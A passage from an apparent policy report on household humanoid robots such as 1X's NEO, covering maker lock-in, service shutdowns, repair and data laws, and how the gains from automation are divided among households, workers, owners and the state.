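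| Account and app | Terms and features | Schedules and use | Remote access, sometimes the whole robot |
| Remote operators | Hours, price and tasks on offer | The inside of the home during a session | Help with difficult chores |
| Maps and learned routines | Format and place of storage | Layout and habits, if stored on its servers | Access to the saved data |
| Parts and accessories | Price and supply | Repair history | Parts that the software doesn't recognise |
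| Subscription | Monthly price | Payment record | The service, or the use of a rented robot |

Some of these ties follow from how robots work, and others are the maker's choice. A map of the home is a file that a maker could let the owner copy. A learned movement is harder to transfer, because motor commands for one robot's arm wouldn't suit an arm with different joints. But a list of preferences, such as which cupboard the cups belong in, could help any robot able to read it.

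A robot can also serve as the hub for a home's other devices. Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, describes a video in which someone asks a detached head from NEO, 1X's humanoid, for a film, and the head finds it and plays it on a television. Some 1X employees already run their homes' devices through such heads. A family that did the same would have to reconnect all those devices if it left 1X.

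### What 1X promises NEO's owners

1X sells NEO for $20,000 or rents it for $499 a month, according to its launch statement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025). Jungco (2025) reports in *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Promises Help With Household Chores* that subscribers commit to six months, or $2,994, and can then extend the plan or return the robot. After 40 months a subscriber has paid about as much as a buyer and does not own the robot. But a subscriber can change makers after six months without having to write off a $20,000 machine.

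1X calls its remote operators Experts, and an owner books one by picking a chore and a time in the app. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reports that operators connect only with the owner's permission and at the agreed time, and that a glowing ring on the robot's head signals a live session. *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder* (Oitzman, 2025) reports that owners can blur people's faces and set "no go" zones, which the robot will never enter.

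If 1X withdrew its operators, NEO might no longer be able to do most of its useful chores. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried the robot in 2025, an operator performed every chore she saw. Sandoval reports that 1X announced an update in early 2026 to reduce human involvement, and 1X's product page, *NEO*, describes a robot that works autonomously by default. But according to Notebookcheck's *1X NEO*, the company had still not specified as of May 2026 which functions would work without human help at launch.

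NEO could probably perform some functions without 1X's servers. Компьютерра notes that it carries a powerful Nvidia computer and makes basic decisions on board. Owners can pilot it themselves with a phone and a virtual-reality headset, and The Next Web reports that they can use a headset to teach it tasks. 1X hasn't said whether these features work without an account.

Buyers will also need spare parts. 1X rates the cable mechanism that moves NEO's joints for two million movements at normal load, and says replacing it is a one-day service. A joint that moved every ten seconds for four hours a day would reach that limit in just under four years. 1X's service team offers repairs at home, but the company has not promised to sell parts to owners or other repairers.

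### What the published terms leave open

1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) give the customer few rights beyond a refund of the $200 deposit, which the customer can claim until 14 days after 1X invites them to order. 1X may cancel a pre-order for any reason and change prices and add-ons until it accepts the order. The customer may use NEO only at home and may not resell it. 1X shows the full terms of sale only at purchase.

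The resale ban could be expensive for owners. If a used NEO would sell for $12,000, an owner who couldn't sell it would need $12,000 more to buy a competitor's robot. The terms of sale may lift or repeat the ban.

1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers contact details, messages, payments and browsing, but doesn't mention the robot's video or sound, maps of the home, or operators. It states that 1X does not knowingly collect personal information from children, which makes sense for a website but hardly for a robot with cameras in a family home. Depending on where they live, customers may have the right to a portable copy of their personal information. 1X may sell or transfer that information in a merger or bankruptcy.

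1X has made stronger promises elsewhere. Jungco reports that the company will not sell the data it collects from household tasks or use it to build customer profiles, and that customers can use the app to review what they share. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* adds that customers can opt out of some data collection. Under the pre-order terms, however, those terms and the privacy policy form the entire agreement unless both sides expressly agree otherwise. The promises about operators, no-go zones and video are therefore not clearly part of the pre-order contract, though a company can still face penalties under American consumer law for deceptive advertising.

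Someone deciding whether to pre-order cannot learn from these documents:

- how long 1X will supply updates and parts
- whether operator sessions will stay included in the price
- what a buyer can still use after closing the account or refusing a later subscription
- how long 1X keeps recordings from the home
- whether an owner can take maps and routines to another maker

Other robot companies publish more. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice* lists what the company receives from Spot, its four-legged industrial robot, including how far it has walked and how often it has fallen. The company gets images and sound only if the user chooses to send them. Anyone can read Hello Robot's *Terms of Sale* before buying, and later changes apply only to later orders. Published terms can still favor the company. Under Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023), a leased robot remains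 entirely the company's property.

### Bargains first, higher prices later

The economist Paul Klemperer showed in *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987) that two identical products stop being equivalent once a customer has bought one of them, because switching to the other takes money or effort. *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), a survey by Joseph Farrell and Klemperer, describes how firms usually offer bargains to win customers, then charge them more once leaving has become expensive.

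Suppose leaving a robot maker costs a household $3,000. It would lose $2,000 on the old machine and $400 on accessories, and it values the time needed to teach a new robot at $600. If an equally good competitor charges less, the household will compare the $3,000 with what it would save over the period it is thinking about. The most the current maker can add to the competitor's monthly price is:

switching cost ÷ months ahead = $3,000 ÷ 24 = $125

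Staying with the maker for two years at $624 a month costs $14,976. Moving to a competitor that charges $499 a month costs the same, $11,976 plus the $3,000 cost of switching. The household therefore saves money by leaving if the maker charges over $125 a month more than the competitor. That limit falls to $50 if the household looks five years ahead, or to $62.50 over two years if the competitor offers new customers $1,500.

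An early discount can cancel out the later charge. If several makers each expect to earn an extra $3,000 from a customer after the sale, each has reason to offer a discount of up to $3,000 to win that customer, perhaps selling a $20,000 robot for $17,000. The household then pays about the same in total as it would without switching costs.

This works only if makers compete hard for new customers, and so far they have little need to. The Next Web reports that 1X said its first year of production had sold out within five days. Tesla has postponed customer deliveries of its Optimus humanoid to late 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Early buyers may therefore pay full price at the start and higher prices later.

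The discount will also be too small if makers underestimate how much they can charge later, or can't afford to lose money on each sale for years. A family that notices the $3,000 discount but not the future $125 a month might also choose the worst offer. Because a maker can rarely promise credibly to keep its prices low, even a careful family has to guess what it will pay. A contract that fixed the subscription price for five years would remove much of that risk.

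Lock-in can lower prices as well as raise them. *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2009) estimated switching costs for orange juice and margarine and found that they could lower prices, because brands competed harder for customers who would later stay loyal. Switching margarine brands is much easier than switching to another maker's humanoid, so the result may not carry over. Farrell and Klemperer think switching costs usually raise prices on average, but note that a firm with many captive customers may prefer to charge them more and leave new customers to smaller competitors. Lock-in can therefore make each household pay more without giving one maker the whole market.

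### What happened when companies switched products off

Several makers of connected products have already ended services that their customers relied on.

| Product | When | What stopped | What owners had afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolv smart-home hub | May 2016 | The hub and its app | Refunds on request |
| Jibo social robot | Announced March 2019 | Most online functions | A robot with few abilities |
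| Amazon Astro for Business | September 2024 | The whole robot | Full refund and a $300 credit |
| Moxie children's robot | Announced December 2024 | Conversation, its main purpose | No general refund; later, software for a private server |
| Neato vacuum cleaners | Late 2025 | App control, schedules and maps | Cleaning at the press of a button |

Jibo cost about $900 and could chat, dance and recognise faces. After its maker failed, the robots played a message telling their owners that the servers would soon shut down. Moxie, made by the American company Embodied, cost about $800 and helped children practise social skills. It depended on a language model in the cloud. Embodied said it had to close after an investor withdrew. The company later released an update that let owners connect their robots to a server at home, but they had to be comfortable installing software and pay an AI developer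 for the language model.

Neato's parent company, the German manufacturer Vorwerk, closed the business in 2023 and promised to keep its cloud service running for at least five years, but the service lasted only about two and a half. Neato owners still lost less than Moxie owners, because their vacuum cleaners could navigate and clean without a server. How much an owner loses depends partly on whether engineers designed the robot to work offline, which they decide years before a company gets into trouble.

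Buyers can rarely find out in advance how long a service will last. In November 2024, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of 184 connected products, including hearing aids, security cameras and door locks. Nearly 89 per cent of the manufacturers' product pages didn't state how long the company would provide software updates. The staff warned that this omission could break federal warranty law in some cases. NEO's launch statement and pre-order terms don't give a date either.

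### Failing makers and dominant makers

Embodied and Jibo had run out of money, so their customers' losses show how much a robot can depend on its maker, but not that anyone was exploiting those customers. A dominant maker would harm customers differently, by keeping the robots running and raising the subscription, moving free functions to a paid plan or making independent repair difficult.

Even a struggling company can impose new charges on customers who would find it hard to leave. In May 2020 Wink, an American maker of smart-home hubs, gave customers a week to start paying $4.99 a month or lose the service, though it had sold the hubs with no monthly fee. Customers had a reason to pay because they had already set up their homes around the hub. Wink said it needed the money to keep operating, but postponed the charge after complaints.

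Amazon and Nest, the owner of Revolv, could afford refunds when they ended products, while Embodied could not. A family worried about being left with a useless humanoid may therefore choose the largest maker, even if a smaller one sells a better robot. Such choices could increase concentration and expose more households to a dominant firm's prices. A household has more to lose if the maker of a $20,000 robot fails than if the maker of an $800 one does. Households also face a risk if the maker is sold, because the buyer may take over their data along with the robots, as the Chinese manufacturer Picea could when it acquired iRobot.

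### What laws and open standards can do

The European Union's Data Act, which took effect in September 2025, lets people obtain the data their connected products generate and have the maker send it to another company. The act could soon apply to NEO, which 1X plans to sell outside the United States from 2027. It would probably cover the robot's records of movements and faults. It doesn't cover information the maker derives from that data through extensive processing, which probably includes learned skills, and it's unclear whether it covers maps. A competitor that receives the data can't use it to develop a rival product, and the largest platform companies, including Google and Amazon, can't receive it under the act.

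Europe's 2024 repair directive, in force since July 2026, requires makers to repair certain products even after the guarantee ends. The list includes washing machines, phones and vacuum cleaners, but not humanoids. The vacuum cleaner entry refers to a 2013 regulation that excludes robot models. Owners of any household robot still get an extra year of legal guarantee if they choose a repair while the original guarantee lasts.

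Some American states require more. Minnesota and Oregon define electronic equipment broadly enough to include a home robot, and they require manufacturers to supply owners and independent repairers with parts, tools and manuals. Oregon also restricts software locks that reject working replacement parts. California requires manufacturers to supply parts, tools and manuals for seven years after they stop making a product that costs $100 or more. Its law lists products such as computers and kitchen appliances but not robots, though the lists are only examples. None of these laws requires a company to keep its servers running.

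Matter, a standard backed by Apple, Google, Amazon and others, lets smart-home products from different makers work together over a home network. Since 2023 it has covered basic commands for robot vacuums, such as starting and stopping. A family can therefore change phone or voice assistant without replacing the vacuum. But Matter has no category for humanoids, and it cannot transfer what a robot has learned.

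Open software can protect owners even when a company disappears. Valetudo, a free program written by volunteers, replaces the maker's cloud on some robot vacuum cleaners and keeps their maps in the home. Installing it sometimes means opening the machine, so few families will do it. Some robots come as kits that the buyer assembles, such as the humanoid in Menlo Research's *Asimov 1 Terms*. That makes repairs easier, but the owner still needs usable software.

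Rules on minimum support most directly address what the FTC staff found. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of connected products to fix security flaws for at least five years, unless people normally use the product for less time, and to tell buyers when support will end. Since April 2024, Britain has required makers to publish the minimum period for which they will provide security updates. These rules would help a NEO owner plan, but a company can keep fixing security flaws and still stop offering remote operators or charge more for them.

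A rule requiring makers to support their robots cannot make a bankrupt company pay its engineers. To prepare for bankruptcy, a law could require robots to keep their basic functions without a server, or require the maker to deposit its server software with a third party that would release it if the company failed. Embodied showed that such a release is possible, but it happened only because staff did the work while the company was closing. Doing that work before the first sale would be much less risky, though, like other fixed costs, it would burden small makers most.

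### Why makers keep robots closed

Makers have good reasons to restrict how owners modify their robots. 1X lists a score for how badly a blow from NEO could injure someone's head. A stronger motor or an untested program could invalidate that score. If a modified robot hurt a visitor, a court would have to decide whether the maker, the owner or whoever wrote the program was responsible.

Security is another reason. In 2024 intruders took control of Ecovacs vacuum cleaners in several American cities and shouted abuse through their speakers. In 2025 researchers published a flaw in Unitree's robots that let someone nearby use Bluetooth to take full control of one and spread the attack to others. A maker needs to send urgent fixes quickly, and a robot should block software from strangers.

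But both companies' systems were closed, so secrecy didn't keep the attackers out. Most measures that would help a household leave also have little effect on safety. Letting an owner copy a map or a list of preferences doesn't change how the robot moves. Independent garages use approved parts and published instructions to replace car brakes, which are at least as dangerous as a robot's arm. Makers have a stronger case for blocking changes to the software that limits force and speed.

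Another reason for 1X to stay connected to its robots is to improve them. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the Wall Street Journal, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better." This justifies asking customers to share recordings, but not stopping them from taking a copy when they leave.

### How to tell whether lock-in is strong

Prices would give the clearest evidence of lock-in once several makers sell comparable robots. If one maker raised its subscription by $100 a month, its competitors did not, and hardly any of its customers left within a year, lock-in would be strong. A growing gap between what a maker charged new and existing customers would also suggest lock-in. Lock-in would be weaker if competitors paid people to switch, or if used robots kept most of their value and new owners could register them freely.

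Researchers could also directly test how closely a household is tied to its robot's maker. They could disconnect a robot from the internet for a week and record which of ten common chores it still did. They could then measure how many hours a family needed to get a competitor's robot to do the same chores in the same home.

Some households stay with a maker because they like its robot, which makes it harder to tell how many stay because of the cost of leaving. Researchers could look at households whose robot has broken beyond repair. These households have to buy a new robot anyway, so changing makers costs them much less than it costs someone with a working one. If they switched far more often than other customers of the same maker, the cost of leaving would be keeping many of those other customers from switching.

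## Who receives the gains from automation?

A household that cannot easily leave its robot's maker may pay more for the robot's work, but it won't knowingly pay more than the work is worth to it. The maker won't keep charging less than the robot costs to supply. The gain from automation is the difference between what the work is worth to the household and what the robot costs to supply. Customers receive it through low prices, workers through higher pay, owners through profits and the state through taxes.

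### Dividing the value of one robot

The consultancy Altman Solon surveyed over 1,000 American consumers for Altman Solon's *Humanoid Home Robots* (2025). It found that 54 per cent expected a home robot to save them six hours a week or less, and that 61 per cent would pay at most $14 for each hour saved. Few of these people had seen such a robot at work, so the numbers are useful only as an illustration:

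6 hours × 52 weeks × $14 = $4,368 a year

Renting NEO costs $5,988 a year, so this household would lose $1,620 a year. The household would break even if it valued its time at about $19 an hour, or if the robot saved a little over eight hours a week.

Suppose the cost of supplying the robot falls to $1,500 a year, including a normal return to investors. The robot creates a gain of $2,868. If many makers offer equally good robots, competition pushes the rent towards $1,500 and the household keeps nearly all of the gain. A monopolist could charge just under $4,368 and take nearly all of the gain. The table assumes that the maker pays the 21 per cent federal tax on its extra profit.

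| Yearly rent | Household keeps | Owners keep | Federal tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 (strong competition) | $2,868 | $0 | $0 |
| $2,934 (halfway) | $1,434 | $1,133 | $301 |
| $4,368 (monopoly) | $0 | $2,266 | $602 |

Even a monopolist usually has to leave some customers part of the gain, because households value the robot differently. Suppose the household next door values the robot's work at only $3,100. At a rent of $4,368, the maker has one customer and makes a profit of $2,868. At $3,100, it has two customers and makes $3,200. It therefore chooses the lower rent, and the first household keeps $1,268. If the maker could charge each household a different price, it could take that $1,268 as well.

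As with smartphones, much of the profit may go to whoever supplies the software rather than to the robot's maker.

Some workers receive part of the $1,500 as pay for building, repairing and remotely operating the robots, but others may lose income. If the household used to pay a cleaner $14 an hour for those six hours a week, the cleaner loses $4,368 a year until they find other work. That is more than the household saves, even under strong competition.

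AI can also make workers more productive. *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI cut the time professionals needed for writing tasks by 40 per cent and improved quality by 18 per cent. The people who had done worst without AI improved most. Employers don't have to pay workers more for these improvements, especially if AI also helps many other applicants do the job. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, therefore thinks competition among AI firms is important for sharing the gains but not enough by itself.

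### What innovators have kept

In 2004 the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the value of their innovations. He compared profits with productivity growth from 1948 to 2001 and treated profits above a normal return as the reward for innovation. Innovators captured about 7 per cent of the value at first, then lost about a fifth of their extra profit each year as others caught up. At 2.2 per cent, the robot's owners would keep $63 of the $2,868.

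The 2.2 per cent figure supports people who expect competition to spread the gains, but it is an average over the whole economy. It includes many ideas that anyone could copy, and the data end before Google and Apple reached their present size. It also doesn't show how everyone else divided the other 97.8 per cent. A small percentage can still make a few people extremely rich, since 2.2 per cent of $10 trillion is $220 billion.

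Later research suggests that some firms keep much more. In 2020 the economists Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated that the average markup of listed American firms rose from 21 per cent in 1980 to 61 per cent in 2016. A markup is the percentage by which a price exceeds the cost of supplying one more unit. Most of the rise came from firms that already had high markups, while the typical firm's markup hardly changed.

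Critics such as the economist James Traina found a much smaller rise in markups after counting marketing and management as costs of production. The choice of which costs to count matters for AI because a developer may charge far more than it costs to answer a question and still lose money after paying to train the model. High markups are evidence of some power over prices, but they don't prove high profits.

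David Autor and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2020. They found that workers' share of income fell most in industries where sales had become more concentrated in a few "superstar" firms. These firms were often very productive and needed little labour for each dollar of sales. Customers may benefit from such a firm's low prices even as a smaller share of its income goes to workers.

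Users seem to have gained a lot from AI so far. In 2025 Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much money they would want to give up generative AI for a month. They estimated from the answers that it was worth about $97 billion to American users in 2024, beyond what those users paid for it. The main developers' American revenue from it that year was about $7 billion. People find such questions hard to answer, and investors were paying for much of what users got free. Developers' revenue has also grown greatly since then, so the 2024 ratio is a poor guide to how they and their users divide the value now.

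### Workers' falling share of national income

Employees received 49.6 per cent of American gross domestic income in wages and benefits in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Gross domestic income is everything earned from production in the country. Employees' share for the whole of 2026 could be below half for the first time since records began in 1929. It had already fallen from 53.0 per cent in 2021 to 50.9 per cent in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' official annual series, *Shares of gross domestic income* (2026).

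Another official measure of labour's share of output leaves out government, non-profit organisations and farms but includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own work. It was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

Workers can receive a smaller share and still become better off. The economist Jared Bernstein gives a simple formula in econjared's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*:

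change in labour share = growth in pay − inflation − growth in productivity

If pay rises by 4 per cent, prices by 3 per cent and output per hour by 2 per cent, workers can buy about 1 per cent more, but the share of income that goes to them falls by about 1 per cent. Workers did worse than this in the year to mid-2026, when output per hour rose by 2.2 per cent and hourly pay fell by 0.1 per cent after inflation, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

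It would still be wrong to conclude that AI firms caused the fall in labor's share of income or received the money. *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2026) dates the decline to the early 2000s, long before ChatGPT, and finds that the fall since the pandemic resembles those after earlier recessions. It happened within industries, not because the economy shifted towards industries that employ fewer people. Richard Audoly, one of the researchers, told S&P Global (2026) that the share seemed to be falling in all industries. If AI were the main cause, the fall should be largest in the industries that use AI most.

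Some of the decline also comes from how accountants classify income. Bernstein cites research by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, who attribute about a third of the fall in the corporate labour share to tax changes that led business owners to report their pay as profit.

Only part of the income that employees don't receive goes to capital. In *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, DiSalvo and York broke down each dollar of gross domestic income in the second quarter of 2026. The figures are rounded.

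| Where the dollar went | Cents |
|---|---|
| Employees' wages and benefits | 50.4 |
| Profits after tax, interest and rents | 17 |
| Owners of unincorporated businesses | 6.7 |
| Replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software | 17 |
| Sales taxes, property taxes and tariffs | 7.0 |
| Corporate income tax | 2.8 |

DiSalvo and York work for the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favours lower taxes on investment. After removing taxes and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, they find that employees received 68.3 per cent of the remaining income, about the same as in the late 1940s but less than the 75 per cent of the 1970s. This refutes the claim that half of national income goes to capital. But by the same measure, capital's share has risen from 17 per cent in 2000 to 22.6 per cent, with the largest jump in 2020 and 2021.

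Tariffs have made the recent fall in labor's share of income look larger, because they add to total income without going to workers or owners. In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), the economist Joel Prakken leaves out such taxes and finds no decline in labor's share in private business between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and early 2026. The data end before the latest falls, and Prakken still expects AI to reduce the share eventually.

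The fall from 53.0 to 49.6 per cent is worth about $1.1 trillion a year in an economy of $33 trillion, which is too much for AI developers to have received most of it. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year, about 6 per cent of that sum, and the company made an operating loss. Chip makers, cloud companies and businesses that use AI may have gained much more.

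### Inequality when capital replaces labour

Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) argue that automation benefits owners of capital as well as highly skilled workers, because it raises the return on wealth. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the Stanford economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, considers what would happen if this continued until machines could do all work.

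Trammell and Patel start from Thomas Piketty's theory that wealth keeps concentrating because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past because capital and labour needed each other. A third hammer, for example, is of little use to someone with two hands. When the rich bought more machines, the return on each machine fell, and wages rose because every worker had more equipment.

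Suppose $100 of capital earns 10 per cent, or $10 a year. If capital needs workers to be useful, doubling it to $200 without adding workers might cut the return to 4 per cent, and owners would earn only $8. If robots can work without people, the return might fall only to 9 per cent, and owners would earn $18. Economists call capital and labour "gross complements" in the first case and "gross substitutes" in the second. In the second case, owners' share of income would approach 100 per cent as robots multiplied.

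Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. They think income inequality could settle at around 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

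If the rich also earned higher returns, the gap would keep growing. If a family with $10 million earned 8 per cent a year, a family with $100,000 earned 5 per cent, and both reinvested everything, the first would go from 100 times as rich as the second to about 409 times as rich in 50 years. Trammell and Patel point out that many fast-growing AI firms sell shares only to large investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

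The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Machines can replace people in practically all work, so labour no longer limits production.
- People still own the machines, and governments protect their property.
- Rich families keep saving, and neither wars nor reckless heirs destroy their fortunes.
- Governments do not redistribute much.

Trammell and Patel don't predict when full automation will arrive. They accept that if AI leaves even a few important jobs that only people can do, wages for those jobs could soar and workers' share of income could rise.

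In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) disputes their conclusions that labour's share will fall to zero and that a global progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht also wants to separate questions that people often mix together in this debate, such as how easily machines replace workers and who ultimately pays a tax on capital. If owners respond to the tax by building fewer machines, workers and customers may bear some of the cost.

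Wages can rise even if labour's share of income falls. If the economy grew a hundredfold while labour's share fell from 60 to 6 per cent, total wages would grow tenfold. This is less reassuring if robots can do every job, because an employer would then pay a person no more than it would cost to use a robot.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital* that economic debates about AI often rest on unstated assumptions, some of them absurd. Secure ownership is one such assumption. Even if Trammell and Patel are right about returns on capital, a person's shares are worth little if a government seizes them or people lose control of the AI systems that run the companies.

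Their theory describes an economy that doesn't exist yet, so present inequality cannot confirm it. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies as part of their evidence that capital and labour still complement each other. If that is right, investment in robots should for now raise the wages of workers whose skills robots lack.

### Paid and unpaid housework

Household robots would mostly replace unpaid work. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2018 that women did about 76 per cent of the world's unpaid care work, which includes housework. They averaged 4 hours 25 minutes a day, compared with 1 hour 23 minutes for men. A robot that did this work well could benefit women most.

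National income leaves out unpaid housework. If someone rents a robot for $1,500 a year to wash the dishes instead of doing it themselves, measured income rises by the rent, and much of that goes to the owners of capital. The labour share can therefore fall even though nobody has lost wages and the household has gained six free hours a week.

In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan showed that many earlier household appliances replaced the work of people other than housewives, which limited how much time they saved women. Gas and electric stoves ended the need to chop firewood, which had mostly been men's work, and running water saved children from carrying buckets. Washing machines replaced laundresses and commercial laundries, so housewives did more of the washing themselves. Families also came to expect cleaner clothes and more varied meals.

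The sociologist Joann Vanek found in 1974 that American women without paid jobs spent about 52 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s. However, Valerie Ramey later estimated that women of working age did about 18 hours less a week in 2005 than in 1900, while men did 13 hours more. Most of the fall in women's housework came after 1965, when many more women took paid jobs. Jeremy Greenwood and colleagues argue that appliances helped make this possible, though their effect is hard to separate from those of contraception, education and better pay.

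A household robot could save less time than its owner expects. If a family spent two of the six hours it freed supervising the robot and redoing its mistakes, the robot would be worth $2,912 a year instead of $4,368. If one person did all the supervising while others enjoyed the free time, the average would not show who had benefited.

Paid domestic workers could lose their jobs to household robots. In 2021 the ILO estimated that there were 75.6 million of these workers, about three-quarters of them women. About 81 per cent worked informally, usually without unemployment insurance or severance pay. Robots will probably replace cleaners before carers, because carers need to calm, lift and understand people. Cleaners might move into care work, but if many did so at once they could push down carers' wages. Some may find work operating robots remotely, but companies can hire operators wherever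 wages are lowest.

### Ways to spread the gains

Governments and companies could redirect the gains in several ways, some of which have had at least a partial trial.

| Remedy | How it moves money or power | Closest real trial |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on capital | The state takes part of owners' wealth or investment income | European wealth taxes |
| Tax on robots | The state charges for each machine or reduces tax breaks for automation | South Korea's smaller tax break, from 2018 |
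| Public wealth fund | The state owns investments and shares the returns | Alaska's dividend |
| Windfall clause | A company promises in advance to give away part of any enormous profit | OpenAI's former cap on investors' returns |
| Bargaining over data | People who supply data negotiate together | Australia's news bargaining code |
| Wider share ownership | More families receive profits directly | American investment accounts for children |

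A robot tax may not fall on the firms that legislators want to tax. If the state charged $500 a year for each robot in the household example, competing makers would raise the rent from $1,500 to $2,000, and the household would pay the tax. A monopolist already charging $4,368 could not raise its price without losing the customer, so its owners would pay the tax. Legislators would also have to define "robot". South Korea only reduced an existing tax break for automation, so its experience is weak evidence of how a real robot tax would work.

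Taxes on wealth avoid that definition, but the rich can move their investments. Twelve OECD members taxed net wealth in 1990, and only four still did in 2017. Several of these taxes raised little because of exemptions and avoidance. Trammell and Patel expect the movement of investments to become a bigger problem. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new money into the one with lower taxes. If capital grew by 5 per cent a year, the investor would need around a decade to have twice as much there as in the other country. If it doubled every year, one year would be enough. Trammell and Patel therefore want countries to cooperate, and suggest taxing large inheritances especially heavily because this reduces saving by less than other taxes on capital do.

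Alaska is the best example of a dividend that people already receive. Since 1976 its constitution has required the state to save at least a quarter of its oil royalties in a fund, which has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment, though it increased part-time work. But Alaska's politicians set the amount, and it fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

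Alaska also owned its oil, whereas most governments own little of the AI industry. A fund that paid out 4 per cent a year would need $8.5 trillion to give 340 million Americans $1,000 each annually. The US government could collect shares as a tax or in return for subsidies. It did something similar in 2025, when it turned grants to the chip maker Intel into a stake of about 10 per cent.

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause, under which an AI developer would promise to give away part of its profits if they exceeded a very high threshold, such as 1 per cent of world output. That would now be about $1.1 trillion a year, roughly eight times the 2025 profit of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The promise is easier to agree to because it costs a company almost nothing at the time, but the company may regret it once its profits pass the threshold. OpenAI originally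 capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap in a 2025 restructuring, which gave the non-profit a stake of about 26 per cent instead.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and users bargain collectively over data. A single person has little bargaining power because information is easy to copy and one contribution rarely matters. An organisation representing millions could demand payment or limit how developers use the data. Vincent and colleagues ask governments to make clear that such organisations don't violate antitrust law.

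Households with robots could form such a group, but if they refused to share recordings, a robot maker could buy more videos of housework from other people, as Figure already does. The group would need something harder to replace, such as records of robots' dangerous mistakes. Australia's 2021 news bargaining code pushed Google and Meta into paying publishers, but Meta announced in 2024 that it would not renew its deals.

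Wider share ownership would give families part of the profits without a yearly political decision. Barr notes that the poorer half of American households hold less than 3 per cent of wealth, while the richest tenth hold 59 per cent. In 2025 Congress created investment accounts that start with $1,000 of public money for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 7 per cent a year above inflation, the $1,000 would grow to about $3,400 by the time the child is 18, which is useful but far too little to replace a wage. The money is also invested in funds of listed companies, so the children get no share of firms that stay private. Trammell and Patel suggest making it easier for small investors to pool their money and for fast-growing firms to sell shares to the public.

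AI developers have also made proposals. In April 2026 OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund that would give every American a stake in growth from AI, and a shift in taxes from wages towards capital. In an essay that January, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for progressive taxation and wrote that the company's founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. The policies would cost OpenAI and Amodei money if governments adopted them. Until then, the public depends on promises that companies and their founders can revise, as OpenAI did with its cap on investors' returns.

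### Data that would settle who gains

To find out who gains from household robots, researchers would need to know how much rent each maker charges and what it spends to supply the robots, including what it pays for AI models and chips. If supply costs halved and rents fell by a similar amount, customers would be getting most of the gain. If rents stayed the same, researchers could use the suppliers' accounts to see which company was keeping it.

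Time diaries could show how robots change the time people spend on housework. A robot maker with a waiting list could choose by lottery which families get one first, and researchers could ask everyone in those families and in the families still waiting to record their housework, including time spent supervising the robot. Tax and benefit records could show whether local cleaners lost income, though researchers would have to survey informal workers separately.

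For the whole economy, statisticians could compare the labour share in industries that use AI heavily with the share in similar industries that don't, excluding tariffs and the cost of replacing equipment. They would also need to know who owns the companies that gain, including private ones. In a Forethought interview, Trammell discusses how to measure whether capital is becoming able to reproduce itself. It would be a sign that his theory was starting to apply if factories made more robots every year while they and their suppliers paid less and less for human work.

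## Do the firms' riches become political power?

Legislatures would have to pass most of the measures that could spread the gains from automation, and the owners who would lose from those measures can spend part of their gains on fighting them. Political scientists have long tried to measure how well such spending works. Their best-known attempt covers American federal policy from 1981 to 2002.

### What 1,779 policy questions can show

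In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page used 1,779 survey questions that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular policy change. For each question, they estimated support among people with a median income and among affluent people, defined as those at the 90th income percentile (about $146,000 a year per household). They then checked whether the government made the change within four years.

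They also measured which way powerful interest groups leaned:

alignment = ln(groups in favour + 1) − ln(groups against + 1)

A group with only a mild preference counts as half a group. The logarithms (ln) make each extra group on a side count for less than the one before.

Taken alone, average citizens' support, affluent citizens' support and group alignment each predicted what the government did. But average and affluent Americans mostly want the same things, so a policy that pleases one usually pleases the other. To separate their effects, Gilens and Page put everything into one equation:

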